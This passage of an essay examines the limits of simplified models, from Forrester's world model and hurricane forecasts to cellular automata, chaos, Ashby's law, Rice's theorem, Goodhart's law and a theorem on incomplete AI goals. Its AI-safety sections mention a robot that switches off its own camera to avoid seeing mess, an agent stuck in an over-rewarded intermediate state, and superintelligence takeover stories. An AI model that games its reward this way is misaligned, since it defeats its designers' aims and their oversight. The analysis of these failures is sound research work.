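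Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy, which weakens the guarantee but avoids overstating it. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated plans against people would need accurate knowledge of the world, so such knowledge must be possible. Third, every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. I find the third reply the strongest, though an explicit assumption can still be false. The second shows at most that the AI could have an accurate model, not that people could understand it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable.

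The verifier has become much more plausible since they proposed it. They hoped that AI would make proofs easier to produce, and in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the equations of fluid flow that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, 2026). The agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Real water can't move infinitely fast, so the equations must stop describing it before that point. Faster proofs don't narrow this gap between a model and the world, which is the harder part of the proposal.

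### Forrester's world model

In 1970 the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems, asked the MIT engineer Jay Forrester to examine the future of the world economy. Forrester built a model of the world that linked population, capital, food, natural resources and pollution through feedback loops. In most of its scenarios, living standards began an irreversible decline by 2025.

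In *Magical systems thinking* (Works in Progress, 2025), Ed Bradon compares this with what happened. World output, adjusted for inflation, is about five times what it was in 1970 and still rising. The death rate from air pollution fell from 185 per 100,000 people in 1990 to 100 in 2021. Bradon doesn't blame Forrester's ability. In 1956 Forrester had helped a General Electric refrigerator factory with its repeated shortages and gluts by basing production on longer-term sales instead of the latest orders. But Bradon thinks a four-stage supply chain under one management is about the most that such analysis can handle. Beyond that, it tends to produce false confidence, because people make their own plans and resist change. Bradon recommends starting with a small system that works and letting it grow, as electricity grids grew from a few lamps and a water wheel in an English town in 1881.

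Edmonds and Gershenson partly defend this kind of modelling. They discuss *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book based on a successor to Forrester's model, and argue that its simulations illustrated how delayed feedback could lead to disaster but could not predict what would happen. They think other modellers were somewhat unfair to dismiss it, since the alternatives were no more valid. They add that the predicted crisis has not come, but it isn't clear that the world has avoided a similar one. They concede that the book presented its results as predictions and that these depended on carefully tuned parameters.

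The defence protects the model but makes it much less useful. A simulation that only shows what might happen can justify watching for signs of trouble, but hardly a decision to stop economic growth by a certain date. However, Forrester's failure is weaker evidence against agent-based models than Bradon's argument suggests. Farmer could fairly call Forrester's model too simple, because although its equations, printout and code took up 130 pages, it consisted of a few global totals and contained no individual people or firms that could respond to a shortage.

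### Many models for the same data

A model with all the right parts could still have the wrong rules. Richardson (2002), in *Methodological Implications of Complex Systems Approaches to Sociality*, uses "equifinality" to mean that a system can reach the same state by many routes. Very different nonlinear models can therefore fit the same observations but disagree widely about conditions nobody has observed.

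In Braess's road network, for example, suppose one modeller assumes that every driver always takes the new link, and another assumes that drivers choose the fastest route. For up to 4,500 drivers, both predict the same trip times, such as 80 minutes for 4,000 drivers. For 10,000 drivers, the first predicts 200 minutes and the second 95. Data from days with 4,500 or fewer drivers could not show which modeller is right.

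Pichler and colleagues met this problem in practice when several combinations of shock and production rules gave good results, because a more severe shock could make up for more flexible production. They could not identify the correct combination from a single figure for national output. More detailed evidence can help. The modellers of the road network could ask drivers whether they would change route, just as Pichler and colleagues asked analysts about steel. Richardson's argument is therefore strongest against models fitted only to totals, and weaker against those whose rules modellers can check one by one.

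Richardson also describes managers who used a simulator meant to give them a feel for how their organisation might behave. They adjusted its settings until it produced the result they wanted, then set out to force the real organisation into the same settings.

Detailed models can also mislead the people who build them. Edmonds and ní Aodha (2019), in *Using agent-based simulation to inform policy*, argue that modellers who spend most of their time with a simulation start to see the world through it, and that the risk is greater with agent-based models because they look lifelike. Such models also contain so many small assumptions that it is hard to notice when one no longer holds. Their example is the cod fishery off Newfoundland, where scientists used increasingly intricate models and at one point overestimated the stock by as much as a factor of two. Inshore fishermen had disputed the figures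 for years. When the government closed the fishery in 1992, 30,000 people lost their jobs.

Edmonds and ní Aodha still recommend agent-based models but, like Paz, they would use models to find ways a policy could go wrong rather than to predict its results. Having several models that disagree is then an advantage, because each may reveal a different danger. The method can't show that the list of dangers is complete.

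### Learned weather models

Weather forecasting is a good test of how much detail a model needs, because forecasters find out within days whether they were right. Conventional models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Learned models contain few explicit physical laws. Developers train a neural network on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, then apply it repeatedly to forecast further ahead.

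These models now forecast the paths of hurricanes very well. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model is, on average, as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were at two, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and their strength about equally well.

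The results are less reassuring for storms unlike those in the training data. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet, a learned weather model, without any storms of Category 3 or above. It then greatly underestimated the strength of Category 5 storms, the strongest class. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean region, the model had some success with strong storms there, apparently because it had learned from those elsewhere.

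A learned model is rich if we count its many millions of adjustable numbers, but simple if we count the physical laws its developers wrote down. Neither count explains Sun and colleagues' finding that violent storms were effectively missing from the retrained network, which was as large as the original. Defaults were missing from FRB/US in the same way. Kovarik's test, whether the problem can appear in the model at all, is more useful for judging safety than either count. A physics-based model can produce a storm stronger than any on record, although it relies on approximations that may fail in extreme conditions.

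Learned models also have advantages in predicting weather that they would lack in economics. They can be trained on decades of detailed records from around the globe, and although chaos limits what they can predict, the physics is much the same every day. Forecasts also don't change the weather, whereas they can change house prices. But even a good forecast of a hurricane's path would be little help to someone who wanted to weaken the storm by seeding its clouds, because the records contain hardly any examples of seeding.

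## Does leaving out detail make surprises certain?

Cases from weather, banking and traffic can show only how often simplified models go wrong. Some writers think mathematics proves that surprises are certain, because nobody can foresee or control a complex system completely. They rely mainly on computational irreducibility, chaos, Ashby's law of requisite variety and Rice's theorem. Each does limit prediction or control, but someone acting on a simplified model needs to know whether that limit affects what they are trying to find out.

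### Systems with no shortcut

An astronomer can calculate where the Moon will be in a hundred years without following it through every day in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many systems, which he calls computationally irreducible, allow no such shortcut. Finding the state of one of these systems after a million steps requires working through all million steps or doing an equivalent amount of computing. Wolfram suggested that such systems are common in nature, and that this is why scientists find complex systems so hard to model.

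Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is an endless row of cells, which are either white (0) or black (1). At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, numbered from 0 to 255. Under some rules the row soon stops changing or repeats itself. Under others, such as rule 30, the row looks random for as long as anyone has run the rule.

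Wolfram inferred from computer experiments that most complicated-looking rules are irreducible, but this is very hard to prove for a particular rule. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered money for answers to three questions about the cell in the middle of the row. One is whether finding that cell's colour after n steps takes effort at least proportional to n (Silicon UK, *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest*). So in 2019 nobody had proved that there is no shortcut even for rule 30. Another is whether the cell's colours ever begin to repeat, which they don't in the first billion steps. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out the simplest kind of repetition, in which the colour stays the same, and leaves longer repeating patterns as the next step.

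Rule 110 can provably carry out any calculation that a computer can, so no general method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. The proof doesn't settle whether someone could answer a rougher question about it with little computation.

### A coarse model that makes no mistakes

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for simpler automata that would reproduce the large-scale behaviour of complicated ones. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and searched for a rule that the coarse cells obey. They accepted a coarse rule only if two procedures always gave the same result: running the original for N steps and then coarse-graining, or coarse-graining first and then running the coarse rule for one step. In symbols,

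P(f_A^N(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = f_B(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃)).

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are neighbouring blocks, f_A^N is N steps of the original rule, P turns a block into a coarse cell, and f_B is the coarse rule. The equation has to hold for every set of blocks, so a coarse model that satisfies it makes no errors about the things it describes.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's best example is rule 146, under which a cell becomes black if it and its neighbours form the pattern 001, 100 or 111 (where 1 is black), and white otherwise. The result looks random. They took blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, a very simple rule under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier.

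Under rule 146, a cell turns black only from the patterns 111, 100 and 001. Three neighbouring cells are all black after one step only if the five cells above them were all black. If the first of the three came from 001, the second came from 010 or 011, which both give white. If the first came from 100, the second must have come from 001, and the third would then be white for the same reason. So the first came from 111, and the other two did too, because 110 gives white. By the same reasoning, five black cells need seven black cells one step earlier, and seven need nine. A block of three cells is therefore all black after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on both sides were all black at the start, which is rule 128 applied to blocks.

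The same method fails with blocks of two cells. The coarse model represents the rows 001100 and 011100 identically, because only the middle pair is all black in each. After two steps of rule 146, the middle pair is black in the first case and white in the second, so no rule for the coarse cells can predict both outcomes correctly.

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, show how much the model with blocks of three leaves out. They changed a small part of the starting row without changing which blocks were all black, and the two runs then differed over an area that kept growing in a complicated way. The omitted detail had large and lasting effects on individual cells, but the proof establishes in advance that it could never affect which blocks were all black. This is a counterexample to Cilliers's view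 that we can never know whether a detail we dropped as insignificant mattered.

The forecast in this counterexample, however, is of little use to anyone who cares about the pattern. If every cell in the starting row is black or white at random, the chance that a given block is all black after three steps is 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. After six steps it is 1 in 2¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768. The coarse model soon predicts that practically no black blocks are left, which is correct and takes little computation to work out.

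### The rules that resisted

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including many that look random. One of these, rule 184, is a simple model of a single-lane road. A black cell is a car, and it moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each pair of cells with the number of cars in it (0, 1 or 2). The resulting model follows traffic jams and empty stretches without recording which cell of a pair a car is in.

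The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because a coarse rule can be as complicated as the original or so simple that it carries almost no information. For rule 110, the only predictable reduction Israeli and Goldenfeld found was to rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step, and they call this reduction trivial. It counts a block of five cells as black only if the block shows the pattern 01010. That pattern can occur in the starting row but never afterwards, so every block is white from then on.

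Israeli and Goldenfeld also found partial shortcuts for rule 110. As it runs, more and more patterns become impossible, and after 21 steps a model using blocks of 21 cells needs only about 3 per cent of the full table of transitions. This saves effort but doesn't make the long run predictable. Albert and Culik designed a 14-colour automaton that can imitate every other automaton, and Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it to a four-colour model in which nothing ever changes. The model correctly tracks three kinds of permanent structure and leaves out everything that happens between them. It works only because Albert and Culik had left part of the rule open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps in a way that suited the coarse-graining.

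Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse model for 16 elementary rules, namely rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or black and white swapped. They couldn't tell whether this was due to limited computing power or something more fundamental. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, ways to turn blocks of seven cells into single black or white cells, too many to try one at a time. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, wrote a program that rules out a whole family of options as soon as one choice leads to a contradiction. They searched every reduction from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells, and found 56 that were not on the earlier map. All 56 used blocks of five or six cells, and many led only to a rule that turns every cell the same colour. They still found no coarse model for the 16 rules,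 and nobody had proved that larger blocks would fail too.

There is some evidence that larger blocks help in general. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A novel algorithm for coarse-graining of cellular automata*, report that the share of elementary rules with a coarse model rises strongly with block size. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested thousands of random rules with more colours and found that nearly all have a coarse model if the blocks are large enough. But they counted a rule as having a coarse model even if only one pattern became impossible, as 01010 does under rule 110, and a forecast that one pattern in thousands will not occur is rarely useful.

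Irreducibility therefore limits exact prediction, but many rougher predictions remain possible. Even so, some systems may have no useful rough model. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for any questions that had predictable answers, whereas a planner usually has to answer a particular question, such as whether trips will get longer. But they also required perfect agreement between the rough model and the full system, because they found no good way to define a small error in a system made of black and white cells. A planner can accept an approximation, and so may have a better chance than they did of finding a rough model that works.

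### Errors that double

In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow until they are as large as the differences between two states of the system chosen at random. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave the idea its popular form in a 1972 talk, where he asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that a forecast is useful until its error reaches 5 degrees. If the initial measurements are off by 0.1 degrees, the forecast is useful for 2 × log₂(5/0.1) = 11.3 days. If they are ten times as accurate, it is useful for 2 × log₂(5/0.01) = 17.9 days. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds only 2 × log₂10, or about 6.6 days. Adding 30 days would require measurements 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times as accurate.

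The errors can't go on doubling forever, because the temperature itself stays within limits. The same is true in a simple equation. If you take any number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x), the result always stays between 0 and 1. Two starting values that differ by a millionth usually give unrelated results after about 20 steps. Yet for almost any starting value, about 20 per cent of the results over a long run are below 0.1, and about 20 per cent are above 0.9. You can't predict the fortieth value from a start measured to six decimal places, but you can calculate the range and the frequencies without measuring the start at all. Similarly, builders can design for the range of weather without knowing what the weather will be on a particular day.

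AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that once errors in a detailed weather model are no longer small, averages of past weather predict better than the model does. It also describes ways to act on a chaotic system without a long forecast. A pinball player cannot plan a shot through many bounces, but can react quickly or aim away from the parts of the table where the ball bounces most. Someone seeding clouds to influence the weather would have to adjust the seeding every day as new errors appeared.

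The same limit applies to an AI, however intelligent. AI Impacts dismisses stories in which a superintelligence takes over the world by making one remark that sets off a long chain of events, because a chaotic process somewhere in the chain would make the next link unpredictable. It also argues that a copy of a human brain as accurate as physics allows would soon differ from the original in whatever respects are chaotic, since chaos in networks of neurons typically takes effect in less than a second. People nevertheless predict one another's behaviour fairly well by rules of thumb.

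However, AI Impacts warns that in some systems the frequencies themselves may change chaotically. They can also shift when outside conditions change, as the yearly flood risk did in the levee example.

### Errors in the equations

The calculations above assume that the model's equations are right and only the starting measurements are wrong. In *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue that mistakes in the equations are worse. With a perfect model, a forecaster can allow for chaos by running it from many slightly different starts and reporting how often each result occurs. If a nonlinear model's equations are even slightly wrong, they argue, this method fails, and the model can't be trusted for the predictions that decisions need. Erica Thompson named this problem the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, because a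 hawkmoth is better camouflaged than a butterfly.

A change to the equation above illustrates this concern. If we replace the 4 with 3.82, the results wander irregularly between about 0.164 and 0.955. If we use 3.83 instead, they settle into a cycle of three values, about 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. A forecaster who used 3.83 when the true value was 3.82 would report that values between 0.6 and 0.9 never occur in the long run, when in fact they keep occurring. Running the model from many different starting values would not reveal the mistake, because nearly all of them lead to the same cycle. The forecaster would still get both ends of the range right to within 0.01.

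In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) deny that such examples show much about nonlinear models in general. The hawkmoth argument appeals to theorems about structural stability. Roughly, a model is structurally stable if every model sufficiently like it behaves in the same way, apart from a slight distortion. Many models are not structurally stable, but a single exception among the models most like it is enough to make a model unstable, even if all the others behave almost identically. That exception may differ only in the shape of its behaviour, and by an amount too small to measure. Chaos in the usual strong sense is much worse, since nearly every nearby starting point leads somewhere far away. Nabergall and colleagues point out that models of the solar system are not structurally stable, yet astronomers use them to predict its motions very well.

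Nabergall and colleagues concede that errors in the equations sometimes matter more than errors in the starting measurements. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached New York, the European weather centre's forecasts predicted the landfall very accurately, while the American centre's predicted that the storm would go out to sea. The difference between the two models mattered more than uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. The ozone hole is a more extreme case, because it depends on chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds. A model without those reactions would never produce a hole, whatever its starting conditions. In day-to-day work with climate models, however, small changes to the equations usually make little difference. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that modellers have to examine the evidence case by case.

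Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail. They restate their claim for structurally unstable models, and hold that any error in such a model's equations limits its probability forecasts in principle. They are right that a model can be close to the truth and still give unreliable probabilities. But that limit may be too small or too far off to affect a decision, and Nabergall and colleagues argue more convincingly that serious errors don't have to follow.

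The two sides give similar practical advice. Thompson and Smith, in *Escape from model land*, recommend basing decisions on the best available estimates of real-world quantities rather than on whatever is optimal inside an imperfect simulation. Nabergall and colleagues could agree, since they also want forecasters to compare models with observations. The two sides disagree about who has to prove what. Frigg and colleagues ask anyone predicting with a nonlinear model to show first that it is structurally stable, which hardly anyone could do for a model of the climate or the economy.

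### Ten disturbances and three responses

Even someone who could foresee every disturbance might have too few different responses to cancel them all. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published this limit in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. In its simplest form, the law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different outcomes.

Suppose there are ten possible disturbances and three responses. The controller has to use at least one response for four or more disturbances, because using each response three times would cover only nine. By the assumption, those disturbances all lead to different outcomes, so there are at least four outcomes. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R different outcomes, rounded up, however well the controller chooses.

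If the sun heats a room by a whole number of degrees from 1 to 10 each day, and an air conditioner can cool it by 2, 5 or 8, the best setting leaves the room 1 degree too cold, exactly right, 1 degree too warm or 2 degrees too warm. The law requires these four outcomes. If only the exact temperature will do, the air conditioner succeeds for three of the ten disturbances. If an error of 1 degree is acceptable, it succeeds for nine. If an error of 2 degrees is acceptable, it succeeds for all ten, even though the temperature still varies as the law requires.

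Ashby's law is therefore not about surprises, since the person operating the air conditioner knows in advance how warm the room will be on each kind of day. The law matters for simplified models because a controller can't respond differently to disturbances that its model treats as the same. If the model distinguishes only warm days (1 to 5 degrees) from hot days (6 to 10), the air conditioner can use only two settings, however many it has. At least five outcomes then remain. With settings of 3 and 8, the outcomes range from 2 degrees too cold to 2 degrees too warm.

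How much detail the model needs depends on how exact the result has to be. If the air conditioner has every setting from 1 to 10, the requirement is as follows:

| Acceptable error | Kinds of day the model must distinguish |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 1 degree | 4 |
| 2 degrees | 2 |
| 5 degrees | 1 |

Ashby's law doesn't apply to some of the most successful protective measures, because they don't satisfy its assumption. Crawford's levee and autoclave each use one response to turn a great many disturbances into a single outcome, so the number of disturbances doesn't matter. The law is a more serious obstacle for someone who needs a precise result from a system in which each disturbance calls for its own response, such as a doctor choosing a drug for a patient with several illnesses.

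### Programs that judge other programs

Landry's case against superintelligent AI also draws on Rice's theorem, which is about computer programs. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Landry explains it by imagining a message from an alien civilisation. Before reading the message, people would want to know whether it could harm them, much as a virus scanner checks a document for dangerous code. Landry says the theorem shows that no method can decide this for every possible message, and that for the same reason nobody can predict, even in principle, whether an AI will be safe.

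The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, is about what programs do when they run. For any property of their behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever do something unsafe. To find out whether some harmless program ever finishes, one could write a new program that runs the harmless one and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe if and only if the harmless one finishes, so the checker's answer would settle whether it does. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can settle this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

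CSER was replying to a paper in which Alfonseca and colleagues used the theorem to argue that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence is safe. CSER objects that the theorem applies to a procedure that must judge every program, while engineers need to judge only the particular program they have written. A program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is easy to predict. Mathematicians have no procedure that can prove or refute every statement, but they can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, researchers have proved that a particular operating system works as its designers specified.

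Rice's theorem also allows a cautious checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety and rejects all others. The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, and this one wouldn't, because it would reject some safe programs along with the dangerous ones. The people in Landry's story could likewise refuse to open any message they couldn't prove harmless.

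*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts the theorem for arbitrary AI systems and describes several ways around it. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so if its input has L bits, someone could in principle check its output for all 2ᴸ inputs. This is impractical because even a 300-bit input, shorter than a line of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values. A more practical method is to build the system from parts that engineers have already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve the proof. Another is to pass every output through a filter that replaces unacceptable ones with a harmless default.

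The filter works only if somebody can write a program that recognises unacceptable outputs, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty. They also show that a guarantee about a language model can easily be lost when the model becomes part of an agent, a system that calls the model repeatedly and acts on the results. Even if the model always finishes its answer, the agent might never finish, and a filter that checked each answer separately would not check their combined effect. They suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. This makes it possible in principle to check the agent, but it doesn't make the agent safe.

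Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER answers that the designers could build it not to. That answer is less convincing for today's AI agents, which write and run new programs as part of their ordinary work. Their developers can still limit how long each program runs and which files it can reach. They then need to verify only that those limits hold, instead of judging each new program.

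Landry's more defensible claim is that nobody can always know a system's inputs, workings and effects completely. It doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, and CSER partly agrees with it, warning that complex programs can have unintended consequences even though no theorem proves them unpredictable.

### Which question the model has to answer

Irreducibility, Ashby's law and Rice's theorem apply even to someone who has left nothing out, so adding detail would not remove the limits they describe. Someone who knows rule 110 completely, for example, still can't foresee everything it will do. These three results are therefore poor evidence that simplification causes surprises. Chaos and the hawkmoth dispute do concern things that a modeller has missed or mismeasured, but how much these matter depends on the system and on the question asked about it.

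None of the results supports the harm claim, because none of them measures how bad an outcome is. The incompleteness claim is true, but no theorem was needed to show it. Whether the surprise claim is true depends on what counts as a surprise. The coarse model of rule 146 leaves out the individual cells, so its users will meet surprises forever if every effect the model doesn't mention counts, but they will never meet one if a surprise has to contradict the model's answers. By contrast, a forecast of the exact temperature at noon two months from now will almost certainly be wrong.

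The coarse model is also guaranteed to be exact only while rule 146 stays the same, and people who act on a model often change the system it describes. If someone alters one of the rule's eight entries so that the pattern 101 gives a black cell instead of a white one, the argument about nine black cells still works and the coarse model stays exact. If they alter the entry for 010 instead, a single black cell surrounded by white ones turns into three black cells in one step. In a row that starts at random, one block in eight is then all black at any later time, although the coarse model predicts only one in 32,768 after six steps. The coarse model can't show which change is safe, because it contains neither pattern. To find out, the person making the change would have to go back to the individual cells or test each change on a short stretch of the row.

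## What happens when a simplified measure becomes the goal?

The coarse model of rule 146 fails only if someone changes the rule, but a measure can become misleading even when the system stays the same, because people start using the measure to make choices.

Suppose a planner tests 1,000 timings for a city's traffic lights and measures how many minutes each one saves per trip. The true savings follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and so do the measurement errors. The measurements are right on average, but the planner adopts the timing with the highest measured saving. On average, that timing will appear to save 4.6 minutes and really save 2.3, because the highest measurement usually comes from a good timing with a large error in its favor. With only ten timings to choose from, the winner would appear to save 2.2 minutes and really save 1.1.

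A forecaster does not choose which cases to predict, and most of them have ordinary errors. Someone who maximises a proxy looks for the cases where it is highest, which tend to be those where it is too high. In this example, the planner still gains by searching harder, but by less than the measurements suggest. In other situations, searching harder makes the true result worse.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

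Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trace this wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, and the idea to earlier work, including a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. They also use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of four ways the law can operate.

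The traffic lights are an example of regressional Goodhart, in which the search selects for noise. Gao and colleagues show that if the noise is independent and well behaved, the true value keeps rising with the proxy, so this mechanism alone can't make further optimisation harmful. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search leaves the range in which the proxy was reliable. For instance, longer chatbot answers may be better up to a page, but not at ten pages. In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the aim share a cause, but changing the proxy doesn't change the aim. Informative answers may tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the system being evaluated manipulates the measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess,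 so it switches off its own camera.

In the related Lucas critique of 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a past pattern is a poor guide to a new policy if people change their behaviour once the policy relies on it. Suppose unemployment has been low in years when inflation was unexpectedly high. A government might try to keep unemployment low by keeping inflation high, but workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and allow for it in wages and prices. High inflation would then no longer go with low unemployment. Braess's planner makes a similar mistake by assuming that drivers will keep to their old routes after the link opens.

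The Lucas critique applies only when people react, whereas a search can exploit a flawed proxy even when nobody does. A planner can deal with drivers' reactions by modelling how they choose, as Braess did, but that wouldn't help with the traffic lights, where the planner needs better measurements or a new test of the option that scored best.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper first presented in 2020, prove a theorem about how bad an outcome can get. They consider a person who cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot whose goal mentions only some of them. Their main assumptions are:

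- The person always prefers more of each attribute, and limited resources make it impossible to raise all of them forever.
- The robot's goal, the proxy, also rises with every attribute it mentions, but it leaves out at least one.
- The robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get, or rises without limit, and nobody changes the goal.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse for the person.
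- At least one attribute the goal leaves out can fall very low.

Under these assumptions, if the omitted attribute can fall far enough, the true value eventually falls below any given level. This holds for any starting point, any choice of attributes the designer includes, and any way the robot carries out its task.

For example, suppose a robot splits a fixed budget between two things, in amounts a and b, so that a + b = 10. Their true value to the person is ln a + ln b, but the robot's goal includes only a.

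| a (the proxy) | b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the proxy is a good guide. When a is 2, an extra unit of it adds about 0.5 to the true value, while giving up a unit of b costs about 0.125. The two effects are equal at a = 5. Beyond that point every gain in the proxy reduces the true value, and as b approaches zero the loss has no limit. A designer who tested the robot only between 2 and 5 would see the proxy and the true value rise together every time. (The example satisfies the theorem exactly if we treat ln a and ln b as the two attributes, since both can fall without limit.)

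Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but can include only two of these in the goal. Whichever two they choose, the total value eventually falls below its starting level.

Amodei and colleagues had described the same problem informally in 2016, writing that a goal that concerns one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". A robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over a vase if that saves even a little time. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but not for every kind of thing that might be in the way. They expect such side effects to be bad on average because people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, which is a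 better reason to expect harm than the goal's incompleteness alone.

Listing every attribute doesn't guarantee safety either, because the designer may give one of them the wrong weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can stay in an intermediate state, useful only as a step towards its goal, or move on to the goal and then wait a long time for another chance. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points but the agent can reach it only once every 100 steps, an average of 1 point per step. If the designer mistakenly gives 5 points per step for the intermediate state, the agent scores highest by staying there forever, even though the error is only a twentieth of the goal's value and the rest of the reward is correct.

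### How a designer can escape the result

The theorem fails if any of its main assumptions fails, so a designer can choose one to break. The simplest to break is the assumption that the omitted attribute can fall very low. If a regulation keeps b at 3 or more, the robot has to stop at a = 7, where the true value is 3.04, which is below the best possible but above the starting value of 2.77. Any minimum above 2 would leave the person better off than at the start. The regulator needs to know that b matters, but not the formula for the true value.

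A designer can also limit how far the robot optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this as a remedy that several researchers have proposed. In the example, the robot would do best by stopping at a = 5, but the proxy alone doesn't show where that point is, because a rises as steadily after 5 as before it.

Another option is to hold constant everything the goal leaves out. Suppose a is 2, b is 5 and the other 3 units of the budget are unused. A robot that may not change b can still use those units to raise a to 5, which lifts the true value from 2.30 to 3.22. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in this case any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. They admit that it is hard to tell a robot to leave alone a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot penalised for any change to its surroundings would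 also try to stop other people from changing them. It is better to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can also be harmful, for example if the robot is carrying something heavy.

Finally, a designer can drop the assumption that the goal stays fixed. The robot can make steady improvements if a person periodically reviews the state of the world and changes the goal to cover whatever now matters most, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or move too fast for the reviews. Suppose it shifts one unit a day from b to a, starting at a = 2. If the first review comes after three days, the true value is at its peak of 3.22. If it comes after a week, the value is 2.20, lower than before the robot started. A robot that can waste resources could destroy a great deal of b for a tiny gain in a, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that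 the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

Combining the last two methods works best in theory. If the person keeps choosing two attributes to trade against each other, and the robot leaves the rest alone, the world moves towards the best possible state. Both methods involving reviews assume that the person can see the whole state of the world and knows how much each attribute matters. A reviewer who has never thought of b can't notice that it is falling until the consequences appear elsewhere. The theorem is a strong argument against giving a powerful optimiser a fixed goal and leaving it alone, but it doesn't show how soon the true value would start to fall in a real system.

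### A health score based on spending

American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one that affected millions of people. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the algorithm predicted the cost of care instead of how ill patients were. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

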